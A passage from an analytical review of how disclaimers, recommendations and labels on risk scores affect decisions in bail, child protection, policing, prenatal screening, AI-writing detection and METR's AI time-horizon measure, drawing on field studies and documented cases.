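Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points, who were almost equally risky. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of this gap came from the labels, which were "moderate" below the line and "high" above it, and part arose because people just above the line more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the remaining 6.2 are the estimated effect of the recommendation. Judges gave lenient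 bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is an increase of about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had not been hearing it, part of the 6.2 points could be due to the level and not the recommendation. To check, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between "low" and "moderate", where the recommendation was the same. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had heard the level in about 80% of the earlier cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives an estimate of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or an increase of 30% to 40%.

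This range depends heavily on the 80%, which comes from less than three months of data. If judges had heard the level in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would put the lower limit at about zero. Albright's second check doesn't need the 80%. It looks at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no points. Judges could already tell from the phone call that these people were low risk, so hearing the level told them nothing new. Lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Together, the two checks are strong evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions.

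The lawmakers' choice of cut-off also mattered. About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been giving lenient bail to only about a third. A recommendation that matched the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4 points, instead of all scores below 14. The same checklist could have supported either cut-off, so judges learned from the recommendation what the legislature wanted, but nothing new about the defendant.

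### Cover for a release that goes wrong

Albright suggests that judges want to avoid blame. People can see the judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would not have committed one. If the recommendation is to release, the judge can deflect blame by saying that the decision followed state policy.

Suppose a judge counts the downside of setting money bail as 1 and the blame for a release that goes wrong as 4. The expected blame for releasing someone is the chance of trouble times 4, so the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 25%. If a recommendation halves the blame to 2, the threshold rises to 50%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 35% risk, though the judge's estimate of that risk has not changed.

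The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Judges who wanted money bail now had to give a reason, and even a small effort can discourage people. Some may have thought that elected lawmakers had the right to decide how much risk was acceptable. Albright's comparisons separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, but they don't show whether judges followed the recommendation because it protected them from blame or for these other reasons. The direct evidence on blame is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

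Many disclaimers leave responsibility with the user, as in "the final decision rests with the judge". If Albright is right, such a statement weakens the protection from blame that a recommendation gives. In the example, it would raise the blame from 2 back towards 4 and lower the threshold back towards 25%, and the judge would again set money bail for the defendant with a 35% risk.

The same statement could also make people follow a score more closely. Albright describes how Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Officials who will be blamed for a mistake are safer agreeing with a "high risk" score. Reminding them that the decision is theirs might therefore discourage them from releasing people whose risk the tool overstates. On this reasoning, a statement about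 responsibility pushes users towards whichever mistake is less visible, whether or not the score is right.

None of the studies covered here tested this. Kupfer and colleagues' message to recruiters about their legal responsibility had no significant effect, but their participants, mostly students, had nothing at stake. The statement would also have to influence the people who assign blame. A line in a report that no journalist or voter reads probably doesn't change the judge's risk of criticism.

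Encouraging judges to depart from a tool may not improve bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges in the setting it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so the researchers had to develop new methods to estimate it.

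Albright's results also cast doubt on a common defence of flawed tools, that their output is only one of the things people consider. In 2019, researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer found that a widely used healthcare algorithm was racially biased. Its maker replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients. This use restriction, offered after the fact, implies that a biased recommendation does limited harm when people have other information. Kentucky's judges had plenty of other information, including the charge and the criminal record, but the recommendation still changed their decisions.

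### Recommendations in lending

Albright distinguishes four arrangements: a person decides alone, sees a prediction, sees a prediction with a recommendation, or has no say because a rule turns the prediction into the outcome. The argument can be extended to loans. If a lender uses the last arrangement and refuses everyone below a certain credit score, nobody reads a restriction such as "do not refuse credit on this score alone" when each loan is decided, so only the person who writes the rule can follow it.

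Where a loan officer does decide, blame is as one-sided as it is for a judge. The lender notices when an approved borrower defaults, but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A recommendation to approve would give the officer some protection from blame, much as Kentucky's law did for judges. An officer who approved a loan despite a recommendation to refuse it would be more open to blame, and even more so if a disclaimer said that the officer was responsible for the decision.

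This is reasoning by analogy, because the field studies described here come from courts and child protection, not lending. Green and Chen's loan experiment can't settle the matter, because its participants were members of the public who would not have to explain a bad loan to an employer. Real loan officers might respond to a score more or less than those participants did.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

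In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, one model predicted whether a court would remove the child from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. Both used records such as earlier reports, criminal justice contacts and use of public services. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child on the report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

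For part of the first year and a half, some of these scores were wrong because the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of a family's records. The tool did not show which scores were affected, but staff had heard the details of the report and could look up the correct records themselves.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. They also often noticed when a score was too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if staff had just followed the screen.

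The gap between 66% and 57% is only weak evidence that staff could discount false flags. Correctly flagged calls were usually more alarming than falsely flagged ones, so even staff who were strongly influenced by the flag might investigate a smaller share of the falsely flagged calls. Finding out whether false flags influenced staff requires comparing falsely flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag.

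The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, made that comparison in a later, more cautious version, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They used 12,680 calls from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, and adjusted for the month, the staff member and the type of allegation. They also tested whether the errors were random by trying to predict them from the other data on each case. Their predictions were much better than chance, so the fault cannot be treated as random assignment. It could only erase records that a family had, so it probably affected families with long histories most.

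Staff still seem to have caught the scores that were too low. They investigated these calls more often than calls with the same true score whose score was displayed correctly. When they investigated, the county was also more likely to offer services to the family or reopen an old case. Because investigators don't see the score, their findings give some independent support to the staff's judgment.

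The evidence on false flags, which comes from only 41 calls, suggests the opposite. Staff were more likely to investigate these calls than similar calls without a flag, and investigators were less likely to find a reason to act. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a false flag, together with the inflated score, multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. If staff would otherwise have investigated half of these calls, they would have investigated about 71%. The researchers call this result not significant because its p-value was 0.02 and they required one below 0.01. By the more usual standard of 0.05, it would count as evidence that staff followed the false flags.

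So staff corrected many wrong scores, but perhaps not when disagreeing meant asking a supervisor. That would fit Albright's account, because a person who overrules a flag in front of a supervisor is easy to blame if the child comes to harm. Another possible explanation is that asking takes time.

It is hard to credit a disclaimer for the corrections, because everyone on the hotline had the same instructions and there was no comparison group that hadn't been told the score was only a guide. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could correct errors because they had the caller's account and the original records, and because many had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with the score may be worse at noticing errors, but the study can't show whether they are.

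Which errors people correct seems to depend on the setting. In a 2012 study, Shawn Bushway and colleagues used Maryland cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges tended to go along with mistakes that were too lenient for violent offences, and to discount mistakes that were too harsh. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff were better at catching scores that were too low.

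### Discretion on paper and at work

Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) presents the glitch as evidence that staff use the tool without relying on it too much. It cites the first version of the analysis but not the later one, which contains a hint that staff followed false flags. It also states that staff "always maintain the discretion" to treat the score as one part of a wider judgment, and it contains evidence of how staff experienced this use restriction.

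In interviews by a team led by Anna Kawakami, some staff said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They were allowed to depart from the score but lacked the information to judge when they should, because they didn't know which data went into it or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly altered inputs to find out.

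The county has since changed what staff see. If the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the home, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol". The software then preselects "investigate" or "do not investigate", though supervisors can change the selection and often do. Hiding the number prevents staff from misreading an 18 as a probability. But it also turns the score into a recommendation, and in Kentucky a recommendation changed decisions even when the score stayed the same.

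The tool did change which families the county investigated. Fogliato and colleagues report that after the launch, the county investigated 77% of calls that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of other calls, down from 61%. To check whether this reflected an existing trend, the researchers made the same comparison between 2015 and early 2016, before the tool existed, and found no such shift.

In an earlier evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) reported that the tool had made investigations better targeted. More of the investigated children needed further action or were the subject of another report within 60 days. But part of the early improvement faded.

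### Random access to a score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which child protection reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned households to have their risk scores shown to the teams or hidden. The trial covered 4,681 children. Because assignment was random, later differences between the two groups of children were due either to the teams seeing the score or to luck.

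In the following months, children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. They also did better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with mistreatment, though the average effect was small and only just significant (d = 0.05, p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index. The county investigated about as many families with the score as without it, so the benefit came from choosing different families.

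The teams did not simply pick the highest scores. Before the trial, the county had used examples to train them not to decide on the score alone. The tool used a family's past records but not the current allegation, so a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse might have a low score, even though state law required an investigation. A child with a long history would probably have a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect.

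This training was an unusually informative use restriction. Unlike the Wisconsin cautions, it told workers exactly what the score left out. The teams had that missing information in front of them, so they could tell when to distrust the score. Their notes suggest that when they had the score, they paid more attention to things it didn't cover, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

Every team had the training, though, so the trial can't show how much it contributed. The teams were also experienced, worked in groups and had to agree unanimously, any of which could have kept them from following the score too closely.

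The trial also gives some evidence of how professionals treat a statement of what a score means. The screen showed each child's score from 1 to 20 and, in the bottom corner, the chance that the county would remove a child with that score from home within two years. That chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15, and 48% for a score of 20. Someone who read 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance would overestimate the risk about fivefold. According to Grimon and Mills, workers knew that the chance did not rise evenly with the score, but they seem to have discussed only the score.

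Ignoring the percentage may have done little harm here. The county could investigate only about three in ten reports, so a team mainly needed to know which children were at greater risk than others, and a rank shows that. Ignoring the percentage would matter much more in a bail decision, because a judge has no fixed number of places to fill and needs to know whether the defendant's risk is high enough to justify detention.

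A second randomised trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), measured decisions at a later stage. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors with access to the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. They treated lower-risk children much as before, and later reports of mistreatment fell. In the Colorado trial, services for high-scoring children did not increase. Professionals evidently used similar scores in different ways, so the effect of a warning in one agency may be a poor guide to its effect in another.

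### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

A technical limit created a natural experiment in another large county in the western United States. Social workers there met in the morning and the afternoon to screen reports, but from December 2021 the computer system could show the risk score only in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 records. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the tool in the Colorado trial.

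Managers had told the meeting leaders to treat the score as an additional piece of information and otherwise to deliberate as before. Haim and Vaithianathan report that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of them to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The score had no clear effect on high-risk reports. The effects were small and faded over time, even though leaders increasingly used the tool. Either the workers had already learned what they could from the score, or they had come to look at it without changing their decisions.

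After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same for both. Nobody can tell how much of that gap existed before the launch, because the county's earlier time records were too unreliable to separate morning meetings from afternoon ones. This makes the evidence weaker than the study's design suggests.

Haim and Vaithianathan also studied the labels on the screen. The tool sorted scores into five categories, from "very low" in green to "very high" in red. The county had deliberately attached no recommended action to any of them. The researchers compared reports just below each boundary with reports just above it, where the underlying risk was almost the same. Most boundaries made no difference. Crossing from "high" to "very high", which turned the label from orange to red, led to more investigations, including more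 formal ones. Crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly led to fewer.

This is modest evidence that workers read a red label as an instruction, because it covers four boundaries and the results were inconsistent. It is more convincing alongside the Kentucky data, where defendants just inside the "low" band were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just outside it, though their risk was nearly identical. Even if a model's maker calls a category descriptive and attaches no advice to it, users may still treat its edge as a decision threshold.

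### How to test a disclaimer on real cases

In all of these studies, access to a score, a recommendation, a label or an error varied, but the accompanying statements about discretion and proper use were the same for everyone being compared. The studies can therefore show how much influence a disclaimer would have to counteract, but not whether it could. The trials in Colorado and Northampton County show that some agencies are willing to randomise what their staff see, so a trial of a disclaimer on live cases should be feasible.

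However, it would need a different design. The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had only one judge, who saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that assigning cases this way can distort the result, because a judge's response to one case depends on what the judge has seen in others.

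Raji and Liu model three ways in which judges' responses to a score could change. A judge who sees a score only now and then may ignore it to treat all defendants consistently, and would pay more attention if it came with every case. A judge who sees too many "high risk" results may stop responding to them, because a court can detain or supervise only so many people. A judge who learns that the tool has made mistakes may trust it less afterwards. In Raji and Liu's simulations using the Dane County data, the estimated effect of the score changed with the design.

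The problem would be worse for a disclaimer, because a judge can't use a score that isn't shown but can remember a warning from an earlier case. If the notice said that a 7 means a 36% chance of rearrest, a judge who read it on Monday would still know that on Tuesday, when the notice was missing. Decisions in cases with and without the notice would then look alike even if the notice had worked perfectly. Researchers should therefore assign whole judges, courts or teams to see the disclaimer, rather than individual cases.

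That makes a trial much larger. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in detentions from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 independent cases in each group. Cases before the same judge are not independent, because some judges are stricter than others. The number of cases has to be multiplied by

1 + (cases per judge − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that is due to which judge hears the case. If each judge hears 100 cases and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is almost 6. Each group then needs about 9,100 cases and 91 judges. A state with many judges could manage this, especially if it introduced the disclaimer in different courts at different dates, so that each court's decisions before and after could be compared.

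Where a court has ordered a warning, as in Wisconsin, researchers could not easily leave it out, but they could vary its wording. For example, they could give half of the judges the existing cautions and the other half the same cautions with the local rearrest rate for each score. They would need to ask the judges for risk estimates as well as record their decisions to learn whether the added rate changed what judges believe, how they use the score, or both. They could ask in only a small random sample of cases to limit the prompting effect that Green and Chen wanted to avoid.

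## Cases in which a result was treated as more than its disclaimer allowed

Until researchers run trials like that, much of the evidence about disclaimers in real use will come from individual cases. Reporters, regulators and universities have documented several examples of people treating a result as more than its disclaimer allowed. These cases involve police facial recognition searches, prenatal blood tests, software that looks for AI-written essays, and a widely quoted measure of AI ability.

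### What a case can show

A documented case shows that a kind of misuse happens, and often how. If a detective arrests someone based only on a computer match in a city whose policy forbids it, the policy did not prevent that arrest, and the records may show where it failed.

Individual cases don't show how often this happens. Suppose police in one state run 1,000 searches a year and reporters learn of 10 arrests made without other evidence. Officers may have handled the other 990 searches properly, or they may have made another 200 such arrests that reporters missed. Proper uses rarely become news, because reporters have little reason to write about a detective who reads the notice, checks an alibi and drops the suspect.

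A case also doesn't show what would have happened without the disclaimer. Without it, there might have been 50 arrests instead of 10, or still 10. A collection of cases in which disclaimers failed will always make them look useless, just as a list of people who died wearing seat belts would make seat belts look useless.

### Facial recognition and arrests

When police use facial recognition to identify someone, an officer uploads a still image, often from a security camera, and the software searches a database for the people who look most like that person. The St. Louis system searches more than 250,000 mug shots, so it can only find people police have arrested before. Brooke Lima, a public defender there, called it a search engine that is "determined to give you a result".

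The city's policy told officers that facial recognition results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case in which two men beat a security guard on a train platform near the city. Months into the investigation, detective Matthew Shute uploaded a blurry image of an attacker whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. The software returned several names, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent tie to the scene.

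Officers then showed six photos to the victim, whose brain injury had left him remembering almost nothing. He first discarded Gatlin's photo and pointed to another man. A detective suggested picturing the two men in a stocking cap, and the victim then chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

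It is unclear whether Shute, a county transit detective, had read the city's policy. Other people in the case had even less chance of seeing it, because police wrote in the complaint only that Gatlin "has been identified". A disclaimer about a search can't influence a judge who doesn't know that police ran one. According to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, the Post had already found that officers often used language that hid their use of facial recognition. Only seven states explicitly require disclosure by law.

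A notice on the result itself may not be enough either. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a state police report named him as a possible match. According to a New York Times article that year, the report carried a notice in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not give probable cause for an arrest.

The St. Louis system's manual also contained a more useful warning, that an image "needs to be high quality" for the software to find likely candidates. By the earlier arithmetic, this kind of warning should help most, because it helps users tell good searches from bad ones. Shute ran the search even though the face in the image was half covered and clearly did not meet that standard.

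He may have thought he was obeying the policy, which banned using a match as the *sole* basis for a decision, because he also had a witness. But the witness's choice was not independent of the match. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart. Suppose 80% of witnesses would pick the culprit if he were in the line-up, and 80% would pick the lookalike if he were there instead. The likelihood ratio, which FDA's formula for genetic tests uses, is then 1, so the identification adds no evidence.

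Other causes had little to do with the software's accuracy. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau, but a bank investigator had sent police footage of the wrong customer. A warning about false matches would not have helped Vernau, but checking the time of his transaction would have. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames police practice. That is largely fair, but officers' confidence in the software was part of that practice, and in one report police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

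The Post obtained usable records from 23 departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence, mostly against their own policies. Each of the 15 did so at least once, but the share of searches or arrests that went wrong can't be calculated from this count. The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in total. A later count by the American Civil Liberties Union, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, includes two from the summer of 2025. The higher number could be due to more misuse, more searches or more reporters looking.

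### Prenatal screening

A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA that laboratories can analyse to estimate how likely the fetus is to have a genetic condition. A positive result means the risk is higher than average. To find out whether the fetus has the condition, a doctor has to take a sample from the womb, which carries a small risk of miscarriage.

The FDA describes genetic non-invasive prenatal tests as "screening tests, not diagnostic tests". In *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022), it warned that patients and clinicians had made critical decisions based on the screening result alone, and that some people had ended pregnancies. It also knew of cases in which a screening test had reported an abnormality but a diagnostic test then found a healthy fetus.

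FDA gave no count, and did not record what the patients had read or what their doctors had told them. Some may never have seen the notice, and others may have seen it without understanding what "screening" implies. They had also received a competing message from the many laboratories that advertised the tests as "reliable" and "highly accurate" and offered "peace of mind".

A test can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of its positive results, as in the earlier example of a disease that affects 1 person in 100. The published studies that the FDA reviewed show the same problem with rare conditions. About 90% of positive results for Down syndrome were correct. For conditions caused by a microdeletion, a small missing piece of a chromosome, the share of positive results that were correct ranged from 2% to about 30%. The disclaimer "screening, not diagnostic" is equally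 true of all these results, but a patient needs to know whether a positive result is wrong one time in ten or 49 times in 50.

The difference also matters for judging what the patients did. Someone with a positive result for Down syndrome could understand the 90% figure and still decline a procedure that might cause a miscarriage. Someone who acts on a microdeletion result that is right 2% of the time is much more likely to have misunderstood it.

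FDA had not reviewed any of these tests. In *FDA Issues Safety Warning Regarding Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing*, the lawyers Mullen, Gibbs and Javitt (2022) write that the warning raises questions about how the agency will regulate tests that laboratories develop themselves. FDA had generally not enforced its rules for such tests, and it excluded prenatal tests from the 2017 rule that requires sellers to check that readers understand genetic reports.

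### AI-writing detectors

Turnitin, best known for checking essays for plagiarism, also sells software that estimates what percentage of an essay AI wrote. The company warns in a disclaimer that the model may misidentify text and "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions" against a student. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* repeats this disclaimer. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* advises teachers to use the score to start a conversation and not as a punishment.

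According to Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, Adelphi University recorded a misconduct violation against a student whose essay had scored 100%, and he successfully challenged the university in court. Library Learning Space reports a case in England and Wales in which a student with autism received a mark of zero after a panel ruled that they had used AI. The student complained to the universities' ombudsman that the software was biased against their writing style.

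Instructors could read the disclaimer. At Washington State University, though, students could not see the report, as vice provost Bill Davis explains in a memo to staff (Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*), so they could not raise a problem before an instructor did.

Turnitin's disclaimer told instructors to look for other evidence, but they had trouble doing so because the score doesn't show where to look. A plagiarism report points to a document that teacher and student can both read. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), from a working group at the Canadian university, notes that an AI score points to nothing anyone can check.

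The working group also cites Bassett and colleagues, who argue that instructors may find false support for a detector's result in the essay itself. Formal vocabulary and predictable structure look like signs of AI, but AI models learned them from human writing. A student's formal style may therefore trigger the detector and then seem to confirm its result when the instructor rereads the essay. As with the witness in St. Louis, the second piece of evidence depends on the same resemblance as the first.

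Bassett and colleagues also show why the same score can mean different things. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written essays and 1% of human ones. If 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so slightly less than half of its flags are right. If 200 are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 8 of the 800 human ones, so 96% of its flags are right. The instructor doesn't know what share of the class's essays are AI-written, so can't tell how likely a flag is to be right.

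Davis makes a related estimate that is slightly too high for the 1% false positive rate it assumes. Washington State ran 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in the autumn of 2024, and Davis takes 1% of this to get about 1,485 wrongly flagged pieces. But the rate applies only to human-written work. If AI had written a fifth of the total, the figure would be about 1,190. Turnitin claims a rate of 1% to 2%, so the true number could still be higher than Davis's estimate.

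Many universities have switched off Turnitin's AI detector. Vanderbilt did so in August 2023, objecting in its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that Turnitin had not explained which patterns its software looks for. The Australian National University followed in January 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Washington State in February 2026. Mount Royal's working group quotes Turnitin's disclaimer as one of its reasons for advising staff against the tool. So the disclaimer may have had more effect on committees choosing software than on instructors looking at a score. That would be surprising if the disclaimer exists to protect Turnitin, as the liability explanation holds.

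### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit, tests what AI models can do. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

On the web page with the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects three interpretations of a time horizon. It is not the length of time a model can work on its own. A two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. One of the measure's main authors adds in a note (METR, 2026) that people cannot necessarily hand over all tasks shorter than a model's horizon, because some are worth automating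 only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 75-minute tasks, but reaches 98% only on tasks of about six minutes. METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high, so the six minutes only illustrates how quickly the usable length shrinks.

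METR's time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using then.

Reporters dropped some of these limits even when they knew about them. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the horizon as the length of task that an AI agent can complete "reliably", though the usual figure is for tasks that agents fail half the time. The reporter had spent an afternoon at METR's office and noted in the article that the tasks cover only programming and AI research. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), which carries a Sky News report, opens with the claim that AI is "getting twice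 as good" every seven months "according to METR", and explains the 50% success rate only further down.

Some misreadings probably come from the name, since "time horizon" sounds like how long a model can work. Others come from people sharing the chart without the page around it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique of the original paper, Marcus notes that METR did not claim that its findings applied to tasks in general, but that people posting about the paper on social media did.

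METR's own update may have made one limit easier to notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. METR had also tested work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Two days later, the headline of Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) left out the 50% success rate but included the phrase "still fails the judgment test". Newsroom America's headline also mentioned judgment. Two headlines are thin evidence, but they suggest that more readers learn about a limit when it is reported as a test result than when it is stated as a caveat.

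Forecasters are harder to fault, because METR is much more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could change a single horizon by a factor of 2.3. Extrapolating the trend for software tasks therefore fits METR's caveats better than quoting a model's horizon to the hour. The trend is weaker support for predictions about all kinds of work. The post *METR time horizons*, for example, takes the recent pace to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence.

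Readers could also have made the opposite mistake of dismissing the chart because of its caveats. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model. The estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the figure literally, but still concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative.

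*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's figures with internal data from OpenAI and Google on task lengths in real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had warned of such a gap because its tasks are tidier than most jobs, but it had not said how large the gap would be.

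### Notices and enforced rules

The person using a result decides whether to respect a notice about its limits, whereas an enforced rule lets someone else reject the result or penalise the user. A rule works much like a notice if nobody checks in time whether it was followed. Most of the 15 police departments had a written rule that officers must corroborate a match, but officers made arrests without doing so.

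The best outcome evidence comes from Washington State University, which does not allow an AI detector to be the only support for a misconduct case. Its hearing boards look for corroboration and expect no single item to stand alone, according to the university's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors*. Davis reports that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the boards' cases about inappropriate AI use ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence.

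The rule stopped punishments that the disclaimer had not, but it did not prevent the accusations, and Davis describes growing distress and anger among accused students. The figure also leaves out instructors who lowered a mark without reporting it and students who never had a hearing. Davis does not give the number of cases or a comparison with a period when boards accepted a score alone.

The rule probably also cleared some students who had used AI. Dismissing 100 cases that rested only on a flag would clear about 47 AI users and 53 innocent students in the first group described earlier, and about 96 AI users and 4 innocent students in the second. By the earlier formula, a university that considers punishing an innocent student 20 times as bad as clearing a guilty one should be about 95% sure before it punishes anyone, but it can't tell from a score whether it is that sure.

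In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that officers must find independent evidence about a suspect identified by facial recognition before they seek an arrest warrant. The agreement also bars arrests based only on a photo line-up that directly follows a facial recognition search, which addresses the problem exposed by the Gatlin case. A judge can still miss a violation if the warrant application does not mention the search, so these rules also depend on disclosure.

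It will be hard to tell from wrongful arrests alone whether Detroit's rule works. A city that averaged one known wrongful arrest every two years would, by chance, have none in about 37% of two-year periods. Auditors could learn more by checking whether police had independent evidence for each arrest that followed a search, both before and after the rule.

A vendor or university can also withhold the score. Since July 2024, Turnitin has shown an asterisk instead of any score from 1% to 19%, because false positives are more common in that range. Instructors therefore can't punish a student based on one of those scores. A university can withhold every score by turning the detector off, but instructors can still find other detectors online. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* advises staff not to upload student work to outside tools, so the university is again relying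 on a notice.
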